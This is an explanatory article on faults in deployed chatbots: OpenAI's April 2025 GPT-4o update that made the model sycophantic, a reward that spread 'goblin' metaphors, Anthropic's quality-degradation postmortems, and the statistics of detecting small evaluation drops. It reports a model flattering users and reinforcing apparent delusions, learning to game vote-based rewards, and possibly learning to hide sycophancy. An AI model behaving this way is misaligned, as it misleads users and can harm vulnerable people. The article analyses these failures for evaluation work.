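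OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while", and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the pre-launch checks. Most of the safety tests that could block a release dealt with malicious users rather than well-meaning users who ask for advice and get too much encouragement.

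The update was not tested for sycophancy, although *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers had been investigating it for years. By the time VentureBeat reported the rollback, the developer Tim Duffy had published a sycophancy benchmark, syco-bench.

OpenAI therefore had to weigh favourable numbers against some testers' vague unease, and it launched the update because of the positive signals from users. That choice is easier to criticise in hindsight, because experienced testers probably feel that something is slightly off about many updates, and a company that held back every one of them would release very little.

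But the favourable A/B result was weaker evidence than it looked, because the tests counted users' votes and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn better votes. Such a model is likely to do well on votes whether or not its answers have improved. The expert testers' impressions were more independent because they did not come from those votes. Willison thought the biggest mistake was letting evaluations and A/B tests overrule these "vibe checks".

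The votes also recorded only users' immediate reactions. The user with the gift shop might give the flattering answer a thumbs-up within seconds but not discover the problem with the rent until a year later. In its first statement, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It has not published the size or length of the A/B test, or how much users preferred the new version.

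### Five days in April

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. It watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as the company wanted. Late that night, OpenAI edited the system prompt as a stopgap. It began the rollback on Monday, 28 April, and took about 24 hours to complete it because it wanted to keep the service stable.

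Users therefore had the update for at most about five days, much less than the month or more that Anthropic's routing error lasted. One reason is that the flattery was so crude. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told VentureBeat that people were talking about sycophancy because GPT-4o was "really, really bad at being a sycophant". He expected later models to flatter more skilfully. A model that praised a business plan only slightly too much could have stayed in service for far longer.

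### A system that worked as built

Comparing a model's results with those from a trusted program running the same model can expose a fault like Anthropic's compiler bug. This check would not have helped OpenAI in April 2025, because GPT-4o would have flattered users even on software that worked correctly.

Training had also worked, in that it made the model better at earning the rewards OpenAI had chosen. OpenAI's mistake was choosing those rewards. Users' votes and preferences in the A/B test looked favourable, but the model became less candid, and OpenAI was not measuring candour before launches.

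This limited the possible repairs, since OpenAI had no faulty line of code to correct. It could restore the old weights and lose any improvements from the update, or keep the new weights and change the system prompt, the instructions given to the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on that model's safety tests, says that system prompts have less effect than further training. Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, took questions on Reddit shortly after the rollback. According to VentureBeat, she considered system prompts too blunt for teaching a model to disagree gracefully.

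She also said that OpenAI's earlier attempts to train models to hallucinate less, or invent fewer facts, had made them hedge compulsively and become less clear as a result.

### Was it a matter of taste?

Jang said that some users had found the new personality's enthusiasm and emojis creative and even inspiring, particularly for brainstorming and design. GPT-4o still had admirers after the rollback. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users complained that the new model was stiff and robotic, according to Surge AI, which runs human evaluations of AI models. If the users in the A/B test also preferred the April version, OpenAI's critics might just have had different tastes.

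The strongest reply is that OpenAI was judging GPT-4o by a standard it had published before anyone complained. On 12 February, ten weeks before the update, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced a major revision of the company's rules for its models. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode* quotes the revision's aim that models should behave like a "firm sounding board" instead of "a sponge that doles out praise". *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' rules, cites the April update as a breach.

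In a later edition, dated 27 October, OpenAI (2025) states more precisely that the facts in an answer to an objective question must stay the same however the user phrases it. The model may empathise with the user's view, but it should not change its position just to agree, and it may not tell white lies to make someone feel better. Users can override the rule against sycophancy, so someone who wants uncritical encouragement can in principle ask for it, but most people who used ChatGPT that weekend had not.

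The objection is therefore reasonable for emojis and enthusiasm, which a company can make optional, but much less convincing for the answer that reinforced a user's apparent delusions.

### What has changed since

On 2 May, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to give more weight to hands-on testing. Problems with behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a launch even if the A/B test looked good. The company also planned to let volunteers try some "alpha" versions before release, and to announce even subtle updates with their known limitations. In its first statement, it had already promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight and to let users choose between several default personalities.

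For GPT-5, released that August, OpenAI scored the model's responses for sycophancy, using conversations typical of real use, and included the score in the training reward. In tests on fixed prompts, where a lower score means less sycophancy, GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's main model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests on real traffic, the main model gave sycophantic answers 69 per cent less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75 per cent less often to paying users. The comparison was with the latest GPT-4o, not the version OpenAI had withdrawn in April.

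The size of these improvements is hard to interpret. OpenAI called the results from real traffic preliminary. In the system card's section on sycophancy, it did not explain the scale behind the 0.145 figure or say whether it used the same scoring method for training and testing. If it used the same method, the problem with the votes could recur, because a model can learn to satisfy a particular scorer. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the system card, accepts that the less obvious flattery is a large improvement for now but warns that this kind of training may eventually teach models to hide their sycophancy.

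OpenAI has since tested for more of the harm that excessive agreement can do. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes an update of 3 October, made with help from more than 170 mental-health experts, and reports that responses to people in distress fell short of the desired behaviour 65 to 80 per cent less often. The next model, GPT-5.1 Instant, did slightly worse than the October version on tests of mental health and emotional reliance, but OpenAI released it anyway. The decline may have been too small to justify stopping the launch, and this time the company had measured it and disclosed it in the model's system card.

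By September 2026 the tests included long conversations with simulated users who deliberately pressured the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra complied with safety policy more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. These tests cover some forms of sycophancy, but not ordinary cases such as excessive praise for a poem.

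Two outside studies have also found improvements, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarises an October 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report. Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence.

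The same report links extended ChatGPT conversations in 2025 to at least seven suicides, one murder-suicide and one mass shooting, though in some cases people had also used other AI models. At least 13 lawsuits allege harm from GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired. These links do not establish that a chatbot caused any of the deaths. The cases also concern GPT-4o in general, so they can't be attributed to an update that was in service for less than a week.

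Evidence on everyday flattery is thinner. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) tested four models with simple probes, such as whether a model retracts a correct answer when the user pushes back. The models showed no sycophancy in 22 of 24 combinations of model, probe and prompting method, and the researchers concluded that the probes had become too easy. On a harder test involving personal disputes in which the user was at fault, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted the user's framing half the time. This is weak evidence about Claude because the test had only ten prompts, but it is a good reason not to rely on the easy probes.

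Many tests also use a single question and answer, while real users can argue for an hour. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* argues that models working as agents become more sycophantic because they repeatedly revise their work in response to feedback, and that more capable models do not reliably avoid this. The *SPINE* benchmark (2026) measures sycophancy under this kind of sustained pressure.

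Users still disagree about whether ChatGPT has become less flattering. In TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, a writer responded to complaints that it flatters as much as ever by trying five ways to get its agreement. The attempts mostly failed, but five informal tests can't settle the question.

### Goblins

The choice of personalities that OpenAI promised after the April episode led to another unintended trait. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models began to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures.

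OpenAI first noticed the pattern in November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. Since that model's launch, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent and of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. This did not seem alarming, but mentions of these creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4. A personality called Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its uses of "goblin". The word therefore appeared about 78 times as often, on average, in Nerdy responses as in others.

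The personality's system prompt called for playful language, which explained some of this. To check whether training had contributed, the researchers compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that did not. A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with these words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets they examined.

OpenAI had applied that reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as training continued, creature words also became more common without the prompt, by nearly the same proportion. The company believes a feedback loop spread them further: the reward made the words more frequent, some of the model's answers became examples for supervised fine-tuning, and later models learned the habit from those examples. Researchers found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's training examples, along with raccoons,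 trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

This explanation is better supported than the one for GPT-4o, because OpenAI identified a particular reward and measured how strongly it favored mentions of goblins. OpenAI's task was also easier here, since a program can count goblins more easily than undeserved compliments. Like the GPT-4o account, this one relies on internal records that outsiders can't check. It also includes no results from a model trained entirely after the fix.

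A reward for an optional personality had led the model to mention goblins even to people who had never selected that personality. The habit did little harm, but a worse trait could spread the same way. OpenAI notes that an ordinary model bug often shows up as a sudden fall in an evaluation score, whereas this habit grew gradually.

In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the researchers found the cause. That model used the words even more than GPT-5.4, although it never had a Nerdy setting. As in April 2025, OpenAI used written instructions as a quick fix, this time telling GPT-5.5 in Codex to avoid talking about creatures.

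The public learned of that instruction before OpenAI explained it. PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI* credits Wired with finding the line, which forbade Codex to mention goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. According to Futurism's *Creature Feature*, OpenAI published its account after the story had attracted media attention. The account includes a command that starts Codex without the ban.

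## Why the companies' own tests missed the faults

Many of these faults came from changes that had already passed some form of testing. Anthropic normally tests changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, has engineers try them by hand, and releases them first to small canary groups. The 2026 caching change, which deleted Claude's earlier reasoning after a pause, passed several human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and dogfooding, in which staff use the product in their own work. The OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter users did well in evaluations and an A/B test.

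### Tests that were too narrow

OpenAI's release checks did not test for sycophancy, so extra questions on mathematics or coding would not have revealed the flattery. Similarly, Anthropic found the 3 per cent drop from the word limits in Claude Code's system prompt only when it ran a broader set of evaluations after the launch. During its 2025 investigation, OpenAI's Codex team was "instrumenting obscure parts of the stack", as Tibo put it, which suggests that nobody had been measuring those parts before.

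A broader set of evaluations also produces more false alarms. If each of 20 evaluations has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm on an unchanged model, the chance of at least one is 64 per cent. Anthropic saw its 3 per cent drop in only one evaluation, but for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. With 20 such evaluations, the chance that at least one would give a false alarm for both models is about 5 per cent, if false alarms for the two models are independent. The drop was therefore probably real, though Anthropic has not published how many evaluations it ran or how many tasks each contained.

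### How many tasks a test needs

Noise was a large part of the problem in 2025. Anthropic wrote that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, whose scores vary by chance, and that these evaluations did not capture the decline users were reporting. Using more tasks reduces this variation, and a standard formula gives the number needed.

Suppose the old version of a system succeeds on a share p₁ of tasks and the new version on a share p₂. Each version gets its own random set of tasks, the tasks are independent of one another, and each ends in either success or failure. The number of tasks needed for each version is:

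n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5 per cent, at which two equally good versions will appear to differ in one in 20 comparisons. The 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80 per cent, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of the given size. The part in square brackets measures how much results vary from task to task. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a fault half as large takes about four times as many tasks.

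A company needs about 2,940 tasks per version to tell a success rate of 80 per cent from one of 77 per cent. Detecting a fault that affects few requests can take far more. Suppose a fault halves the success rate, from 80 to 40 per cent, on the requests it affects. If it affects 0.8 per cent of all requests, the initial share in Anthropic's routing error, overall success falls by 0.32 percentage points. If it affects 16 per cent, as in that error's worst hour, overall success falls by 6.4 points. The halving is an assumption, because Anthropic has not disclosed how much worse the misrouted answers were.

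| Overall success rate | Separate tasks for each version | Same tasks, 20% of results differ | Same tasks, 10% of results differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 77% | 2,940 | 1,740 | 860 |
| 80% to 79.68% (0.8% of requests affected) | 246,700 | 153,300 | 76,600 |
| 80% to 73.6% (16% of requests affected) | 680 | 380 | 180 |

On these assumptions, a test of modest size run on the live service on 31 August 2025, when the routing error peaked, could have caught it. The same test would almost certainly have missed the error during its first 24 days, when it affected 0.8 per cent of requests.

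*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a more general version of the formula and suggests that new evaluations contain at least 1,000 questions. Miller wrote the paper at Anthropic nine months before the routing error began, so the company had this expertise. Anthropic has not disclosed whether the people who tested its deployments used it.

Popular benchmarks are often smaller than that. HumanEval has 164 coding problems. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates that two models scoring near 50 per cent on it must differ by at least 11 percentage points for a simple comparison of their scores to be significant. SWE-bench Verified tests models on 500 real software bugs. By Wang's rule of thumb for noise, running each version once, with scores around 80 per cent, would reliably detect only drops of about five points or more, and so could miss the 3 per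 cent drop caused by Claude Code's word limits.

### Reusing the same tasks

The last two columns of the table show how many tasks a company needs if it gives both versions the same ones. With separate tasks, the new version may do worse only because it happened to get harder ones. With shared tasks, the difficulty is the same for both, and only the tasks on which their results differ carry information. If d is the share of tasks with different results, the formula becomes:

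n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [d − (p₁ − p₂)²] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If the results of two versions with success rates of 80 and 77 per cent were unrelated, the versions would disagree on about 34 per cent of tasks, and the test would again require 2,940 tasks. Two versions of one model tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so they disagree less often and the test can be smaller.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model's test results change. At a temperature of zero, harmless changes such as switching to another type of GPU changed 1.3 to 2.8 per cent of results. Most of the compressed models tested, which use shorter numbers to save memory or time, differed from the originals on 3 to 13 per cent of tasks. At a temperature of 0.3, which makes the choice of words partly random, about 20 per cent of results on one benchmark changed from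 run to run. Chatbots normally choose words partly at random too, so that figure is probably more realistic for them.

The Amazon researchers adapted a test that the statistician McNemar published in 1947. It ignores tasks on which both versions succeed or both fail. If neither version is better, the old one should win about half of the remaining tasks. Suppose it wins 60 out of 100. Chance alone would produce at least that many wins about 3 per cent of the time.

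Kübler and colleagues report that their method can detect a drop as small as 0.3 points, but the evidence for this is thin, because a harmless change would produce such a result about once in 40 tries and they tested 17 variants. Their evidence for a 0.79-point drop in a smaller model is much stronger, since chance would produce that result less than once in 50,000 tries. A company that ignored any drop of less than two points would have missed the drop in the smaller model.

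The comparison also exposed an apparent software fault. One compressed model's score fell from 57 to 18 per cent on the inference engine vLLM, but fell far less when the researchers spot-checked it on another program.

Companies can also reduce the computation these tests need by using fewer questions. On 5,604 of the 12,032 questions in one benchmark, the original model got the same result in all ten runs. Removing those questions almost halved the benchmark but kept 86 to 89 per cent of the questions on which two compressed models differed from the original.

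Another method is to ask each question several times and average the results. Wang found that this, combined with shared tasks, reduced the smallest detectable difference on HumanEval from 11 points to between 2 and 4. In Miller's example of a 198-question evaluation, asking each question ten times instead of once reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

Engineers can check in advance whether an evaluation is large enough to detect a given drop in quality. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes dividing the number of tasks in the evaluation by the number needed; a result below 1 means the evaluation is too small. Detecting a three-point drop when 10 per cent of results differ between versions requires 860 tasks, so a 500-task evaluation scores 0.58.

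All these figures may be optimistic. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations understate their standard errors, the usual measure of chance variation, by 40 to 60 per cent. An engineer who planned a test using these understated errors would need about three to six times as many tasks as planned. One common cause is treating related questions as independent. Miller found that on a benchmark with many questions about each text, the true standard error was three times the simple estimate.

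### Tests that never reached the fault

The calculations apply only if test requests take the same path as users' requests. If a company runs its evaluations on separate servers, a routing error doesn't affect them, so the difference between the versions is zero and adding more tasks won't reveal the fault. After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on "true production systems", and gave the routing error as an example of what they should catch. Its earlier evaluations probably covered that path poorly, if at all.

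Even tests on the live service could miss a routing error, because Anthropic's routing tends to keep a user on the same server. Suppose a company runs one evaluation a day, and all its requests stay on whichever group of servers receives the first. If 0.8 per cent of traffic goes to the wrong group, the company would need about 86 days to have an even chance of testing that group. The evaluation would then score 40 per cent instead of 80, but the score would return to normal the next day, and engineers might dismiss the bad result as a glitch. Spreading the tasks over many separate sessions would avoid this.

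In 2026, Anthropic's staff often used a different version of Claude Code from its customers. Two experiments unrelated to the caching bug also made it hard to reproduce. One, limited to staff, changed how the servers queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning, and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic reports that this is why its staff missed the bug even when they tested the public version. It does not say whether the display experiment also suppressed the bug for some customers.

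The caching bug also required a session that had been idle for more than an hour. Automated tests usually open a session, complete a task and close it within minutes. Engineers could simulate the delay, but only if somebody thought to write that test. The 2025 compiler bug likewise appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations.

### Repaired mistakes and mixed symptoms

Anthropic says its 2025 evaluations also missed the decline because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If a fault puts a wrong variable name into a program, Claude may run the program, see the error and correct it. An evaluation that checks only the finished program records a success, even though a user would have waited longer and used more of their usage allowance.

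Counting the repairs would make such a fault much easier to detect. Suppose a fault adds a mistake to 10 tasks in every 100 and the model repairs nine of them. The success rate falls from 80 to 79 per cent, and detecting that drop takes about 25,600 separate tasks per version. If the model normally repairs a mistake in 20 per cent of tasks, that share rises to 29 per cent, and detecting the rise takes about 350 tasks per version. Neither of Anthropic's postmortems mentions a measurement of this kind.

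In both 2025 and 2026, overlapping changes made the symptoms harder to interpret because together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Tests before a release can also miss faults caused by overlap, because changes that look harmless separately may do damage together, as OpenAI suspected of its GPT-4o update.

Privacy rules slowed the 2025 investigation too. Anthropic restricts how and when its engineers can read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. Engineers could see complaints increasing but could not examine the answers behind them. These restrictions are worth having, and a company can partly work around them by sending its own test questions through the live service, which exposes no user conversations.

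### Warnings that the companies overruled

In two cases the company had evidence of a problem before the release. OpenAI gave more weight to favourable numbers than to its expert testers' unease about GPT-4o, and Anthropic accepted the slight loss of intelligence that its tests had shown at medium effort. Larger evaluations would not have helped OpenAI, because they would only have measured the same things more precisely. They would not have helped Anthropic much either, because it already knew about the loss but had misjudged how much its customers would mind.

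Early complaints from users also gave some warning, but in both 2025 and 2026 Anthropic found them hard to distinguish from the normal variation in feedback.

### How long the faults lasted

The table gives the time from the introduction of each of five faults at Anthropic to its first fix.

| Fault | Introduced | First fix | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 5 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 30 |
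| Corrupted output | 25 August 2025 | 2 September 2025 | 8 |
| Lower default effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 34 |
| Reasoning deleted after a pause | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 15 |
| Word limits in the system prompt | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 4 |

These intervals include time spent on diagnosis, repair and sometimes hesitation, as well as detection. Anthropic knew about the lower effort setting from the start and heard complaints soon afterwards, so most of the longest interval, 34 days, went on deciding whether to reverse it. The company took more than a week to find and confirm the cause of the caching bug.

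The word limits lasted only four days, which is also untypical. Anthropic had already been investigating complaints since early March when it released the new prompt. Without that investigation, the limits might have lasted much longer, especially since the company's usual tests had found nothing wrong with them.

The 8 days for corrupted output apply to Sonnet 4. Anthropic had reversed the same fault on Opus 4.1 in less than three.

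### What Anthropic promised to change

Anthropic announced changes to its testing after each episode. The table matches these changes to the gaps they address and lists the evidence from the two postmortems that the changes work.

| Gap | Promised change | Year | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy evaluations | Evaluations that better separate working from broken software | 2025 | Anthropic said it had built some, but gave no results |
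| Tests away from live traffic | Continuous quality evaluations on production systems | 2025 | A quick all-clear for the API in 2026 |
| No check for stray characters | A test for unexpected characters before deployment | 2025 | None |
| Limits on reading conversations | Tools for investigating user feedback without sacrificing privacy | 2025 | None |
| Staff on different versions | More staff on the exact public version of Claude Code | 2026 | None |
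| Reviews that missed the caching bug | An automated code reviewer that can see more of the related code | 2026 | It found the bug in a later trial |
| Too few tests of prompt changes | Broad evaluations of every prompt change, and tests that remove one line at a time | 2026 | Such a test found the word limits |
| Quick releases to everyone | Soak periods (a trial of a change before its full release), and gradual rollouts | 2026 | None |

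The best evidence concerns ablations, which are tests that remove lines from the prompt. An ablation found a fault that weeks of ordinary testing had missed, and Anthropic immediately reversed the prompt change. But the company ran the ablation after customers had received the new prompt. Anthropic has promised to run ablations routinely, and the value of that promise depends on whether it runs them before a release.

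The trial of the code reviewer is less convincing. Anthropic had two of its models review the code changes that caused the caching bug. With access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. But the engineers already knew that the code contained a serious bug and which other code the model needed to see. Anthropic did not report how often the reviewer flags correct code or how many other bugs it finds.

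Using the public version would help staff notice faults that affect ordinary customers. It would not have been enough to catch the caching bug, because the display experiment hid the bug in the public version too. Staff would also have to use the product as customers do, including returning to old sessions.

Gradual rollouts have a similar limit. Releasing a change to 1 per cent of users first reduces the number it can harm, but it reveals a decline in quality only if someone measures quality in that group. Anthropic was already using canary groups in 2025 and still released three faults. The company also promised the soak periods and gradual rollouts only for changes that "could trade off against intelligence", so their value depends largely on who decides which changes qualify. The lower effort setting clearly does. The caching change may not have seemed to qualify, because its purpose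 was efficiency, and the load-balancing change of August 2025 would not have either, because Anthropic considered it routine.

Continuous evaluation also needs a strict threshold for alarms. Suppose a company tests five models on three kinds of chip every day. At a significance level of 5 per cent, it would get about five false alarms a week. At 0.1 per cent, it would get about one every two months, but each test would need slightly more than twice as many tasks. False alarms are already a problem. Chen and colleagues found that 11.0 per cent of the generative AI incidents raised by Microsoft's automatic monitors were false alarms, compared with 3.8 per cent for the company's other cloud services.

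### The same problem in another layer

Anthropic published its second postmortem seven months after the first. It described faults in the harness, whereas the promises Anthropic made in 2025 had mostly concerned the servers and the software that runs the models. An evaluation that sends questions directly to a model through the API does not use Claude Code's system prompt, its default effort setting or its handling of old sessions, so it could run continuously and still miss all three of the 2026 changes.

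The 2026 episode therefore does not show that the earlier remedies failed where Anthropic applied them, and there is some evidence that they helped. In 2025 the company needed weeks to find the faults in its servers, but in 2026 it was "able to immediately confirm" that the API and the inference software were unaffected, which continuous evaluations on the live service should make possible.

But Anthropic did not publish the results behind this statement or explain how it had checked. A test too insensitive to detect a fault would also give an immediate all-clear. One way to check a test is to run it on cases where the correct result is already known, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes. The test should find no difference between two sets of answers from the same model, and it should detect a deliberately damaged version. The same method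 could be used to check the evaluations Anthropic has promised for telling working software from broken software, but the company has not published how often they succeed.

It is harder to excuse Anthropic for repeating its more general mistakes. In 2025 it admitted that its evaluations did not capture what users were reporting and that it lacked a clear way to connect complaints with recent changes. In 2026 its evaluations again failed at first to reproduce the problem, and the company again took weeks to match complaints to particular changes. It had promised to run quality evaluations "in more places", but apparently it either did not run them on the product that many of its most demanding customers used, or ran evaluations there that were not sensitive enough.

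LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that developers need a signal while a problem is happening, not a detailed explanation several weeks later. Five days earlier, Anthropic had announced in its postmortem an account on X, @ClaudeDevs, to explain its product decisions, and promised to post the same updates on GitHub. Neither postmortem includes a promise to publish regular quality measurements, which would let customers see a decline without waiting for Anthropic to explain it.

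### Faults fixed without a postmortem

In the published accounts, users often seem to notice problems before the company does. This is partly a selection effect, because a company has little reason to write publicly about a fault its tests caught before release, but has to explain one that users have complained about for weeks.

Suppose a company has 100 faults in a year. Its tests catch 80, users are the first to notice 15, and nobody notices the other five. If the company publishes postmortems only for the 15, users will have been the first to notice the fault in every published case, but in only 15 per cent of all cases.

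Some faults become public only by accident. Anthropic described the dropped tokens it had found in December 2024 only because removing its workaround later exposed the compiler bug. RBC-Ukraine's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила* reported Anthropic's response to new complaints about Claude in late November 2026. Edwin Arbus of the company's communications team denied that it degrades answers about AI research, but said it had quickly fixed an error from the first two days of Claude Fable 5. According to the report, he gave no details.

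Status pages are a poor substitute because they mostly record faults that cause visible errors. For example, Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) concerns failed requests on 27 November. Anthropic announced a fix six minutes after its first message about the failures.

Microsoft's internal records include incidents that the public never heard about. Automatic monitors detected most of the generative AI incidents in those records, but the share is probably lower for silent degradations. The records also cover outages and slow responses, which monitors detect easily, and Chen and colleagues note that users often report bad answers that come without an error. Users may well be the first to notice many silent degradations, though not as many as the postmortems suggest.

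The same selection makes it hard to judge Anthropic's remedies. A fault that a test catches before release leaves no public trace, while one that it misses may lead to another postmortem. Anthropic has published no new postmortem about its servers since September 2025. This could mean that its server tests now work, that no serious fault has occurred, or that the company fixed some faults without writing about them. Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing how many faults each kind of test has caught.

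## What user complaints can and cannot show

Users also complain about models that have not changed. In 2023, researchers argued publicly about whether GPT-4 had really got worse.

### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

By July 2023, many AI enthusiasts had believed for a couple of months that GPT-4 was getting worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) seemed to confirm this in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In their best-known test, they asked the model whether a number such as 17,077 is prime and told it to think step by step. The paper's first version reported that GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6 per cent in March to 2.4 per cent in June.

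Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, noticed that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100 per cent. They tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version "composite". Even the March version's long answers involved little calculation. In one, it listed the possible divisors of 19,997 and declared the number prime without dividing by any of them.

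Narayanan and Kapoor argued more broadly that a model's capability differs from its behaviour. A model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, which takes months and is not repeated for the same model. Its response to a particular prompt depends heavily on fine-tuning, which is cheaper and which developers do regularly. Fine-tuning can suppress a capability without removing it. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but that the paper they examined contained no evidence of a lost capability.

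Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added 500 composite numbers and a second mathematical test, counting the "happy" numbers in a short range. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 is happy because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy. The last row is calculated from the gains the researchers reported from telling the model to think step by step.

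| Test of GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Primes only, with "think step by step" | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Primes and composites, with "think step by step" | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Primes and composites, without it | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| Happy numbers, with "think step by step" | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Happy numbers, without it | 27.0% | 32.0% |

The March version still does better on the fairer prime test, but much of its advantage may come from easy numbers. If it again recognised 97.6 per cent of the primes, it must have recognised about 70 per cent of the composites. The researchers used numbers between 1,000 and 20,000. About 67 per cent of the composites in that range are even or end in 5, so checking only the last digit would give nearly the same score. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with a factor below 30 to prevent such shortcuts.

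The happy-number test is better evidence because a model can't score well by always saying yes or always saying no. The June version did far worse than the March version when instructed to reason, but slightly better without that instruction. It mostly ignored the instruction, and the average answer shrank from about 2,160 characters in March to 10 in June. This fits the view that the model's behaviour had changed more than its capability.

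A model may still be able to do a task when prompted differently, but that is little help to someone whose usual prompt no longer works. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted this and warned that a change in behaviour could break software built on GPT-4. Some of the 2023 complaints may therefore have been right about the answers people received, even if the model could have given better ones.

The tests also don't establish that GPT-4 had become worse overall. It improved on questions that require combining several facts. In the coding test, the researchers checked only whether the output would run unedited, so the June version lost marks for adding text around its code. Zou, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that it was "very difficult to say, in general" whether the models were getting better or worse (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*).

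### Harsher votes on unchanged models

People who doubted that GPT-4 had declined suggested instead that heavy users notice more of its limitations. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested the related idea that people's standards rise over time. They used data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where a visitor writes a prompt, receives answers from two models, and votes for one of them, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

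The researchers analysed 1,260,967 votes on pairs of "frozen" models, meaning dated versions that developers promise not to change and open models with fixed, published weights. If the same pair receives more "both are bad" votes over time, the likely reasons are changes in the voters, their prompts, the website or the software running the models.

In the researchers' model, a voter rejects both answers when:

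max(qₐ, q_b) < r

Here qₐ and q_b are the quality of the two answers as the voter sees it, and r is the lowest quality the voter will accept. Suppose two voters both rate the answers 6 and 5 out of 10. A voter who requires 5.5 chooses the first answer, but one who requires 6.5 rejects both. Both voters still rate the first answer higher, so a rise in standards doesn't necessarily change the ranking.

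The results fit this prediction. The researchers gave each pair of models its own baseline and estimated the average change per month. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with an average share of 17.1 per cent over the whole period. The share rose in all fourteen pairs with at least 50 votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent overall.

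Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. The ranking was less stable in 2023, when that share fell by as much as 9.4 points, but only 8 per cent of the votes are from that year.

A change in who votes could have the same effect, for example if enthusiasts arrived first and sceptics later. The researchers followed 24,508 voters for at least a month each and found that the same voter's "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month. When they compared the same voter's judgments of the same pair more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points a month, though this estimate uses only 11,642 votes. New voters were also harsher than earlier newcomers, by 1.25 points for each month later they arrived. Arena identifies voters by network address, so it may count several people sharing a connection as one voter.

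Rising standards could mislead a company that tracks the ratings of a single model. Of the 18 frozen models with enough votes to track separately, 17 seemed to get significantly worse. For each model, the researchers used pairs that did not include it to estimate how much harsher voters had become, then subtracted this from the model's own trend. The average rise in rejections fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. A company could make the same adjustment for its own service. If rejections of its current model rise by 8 points and rejections of the frozen models rise by 7, only one point is left to explain.

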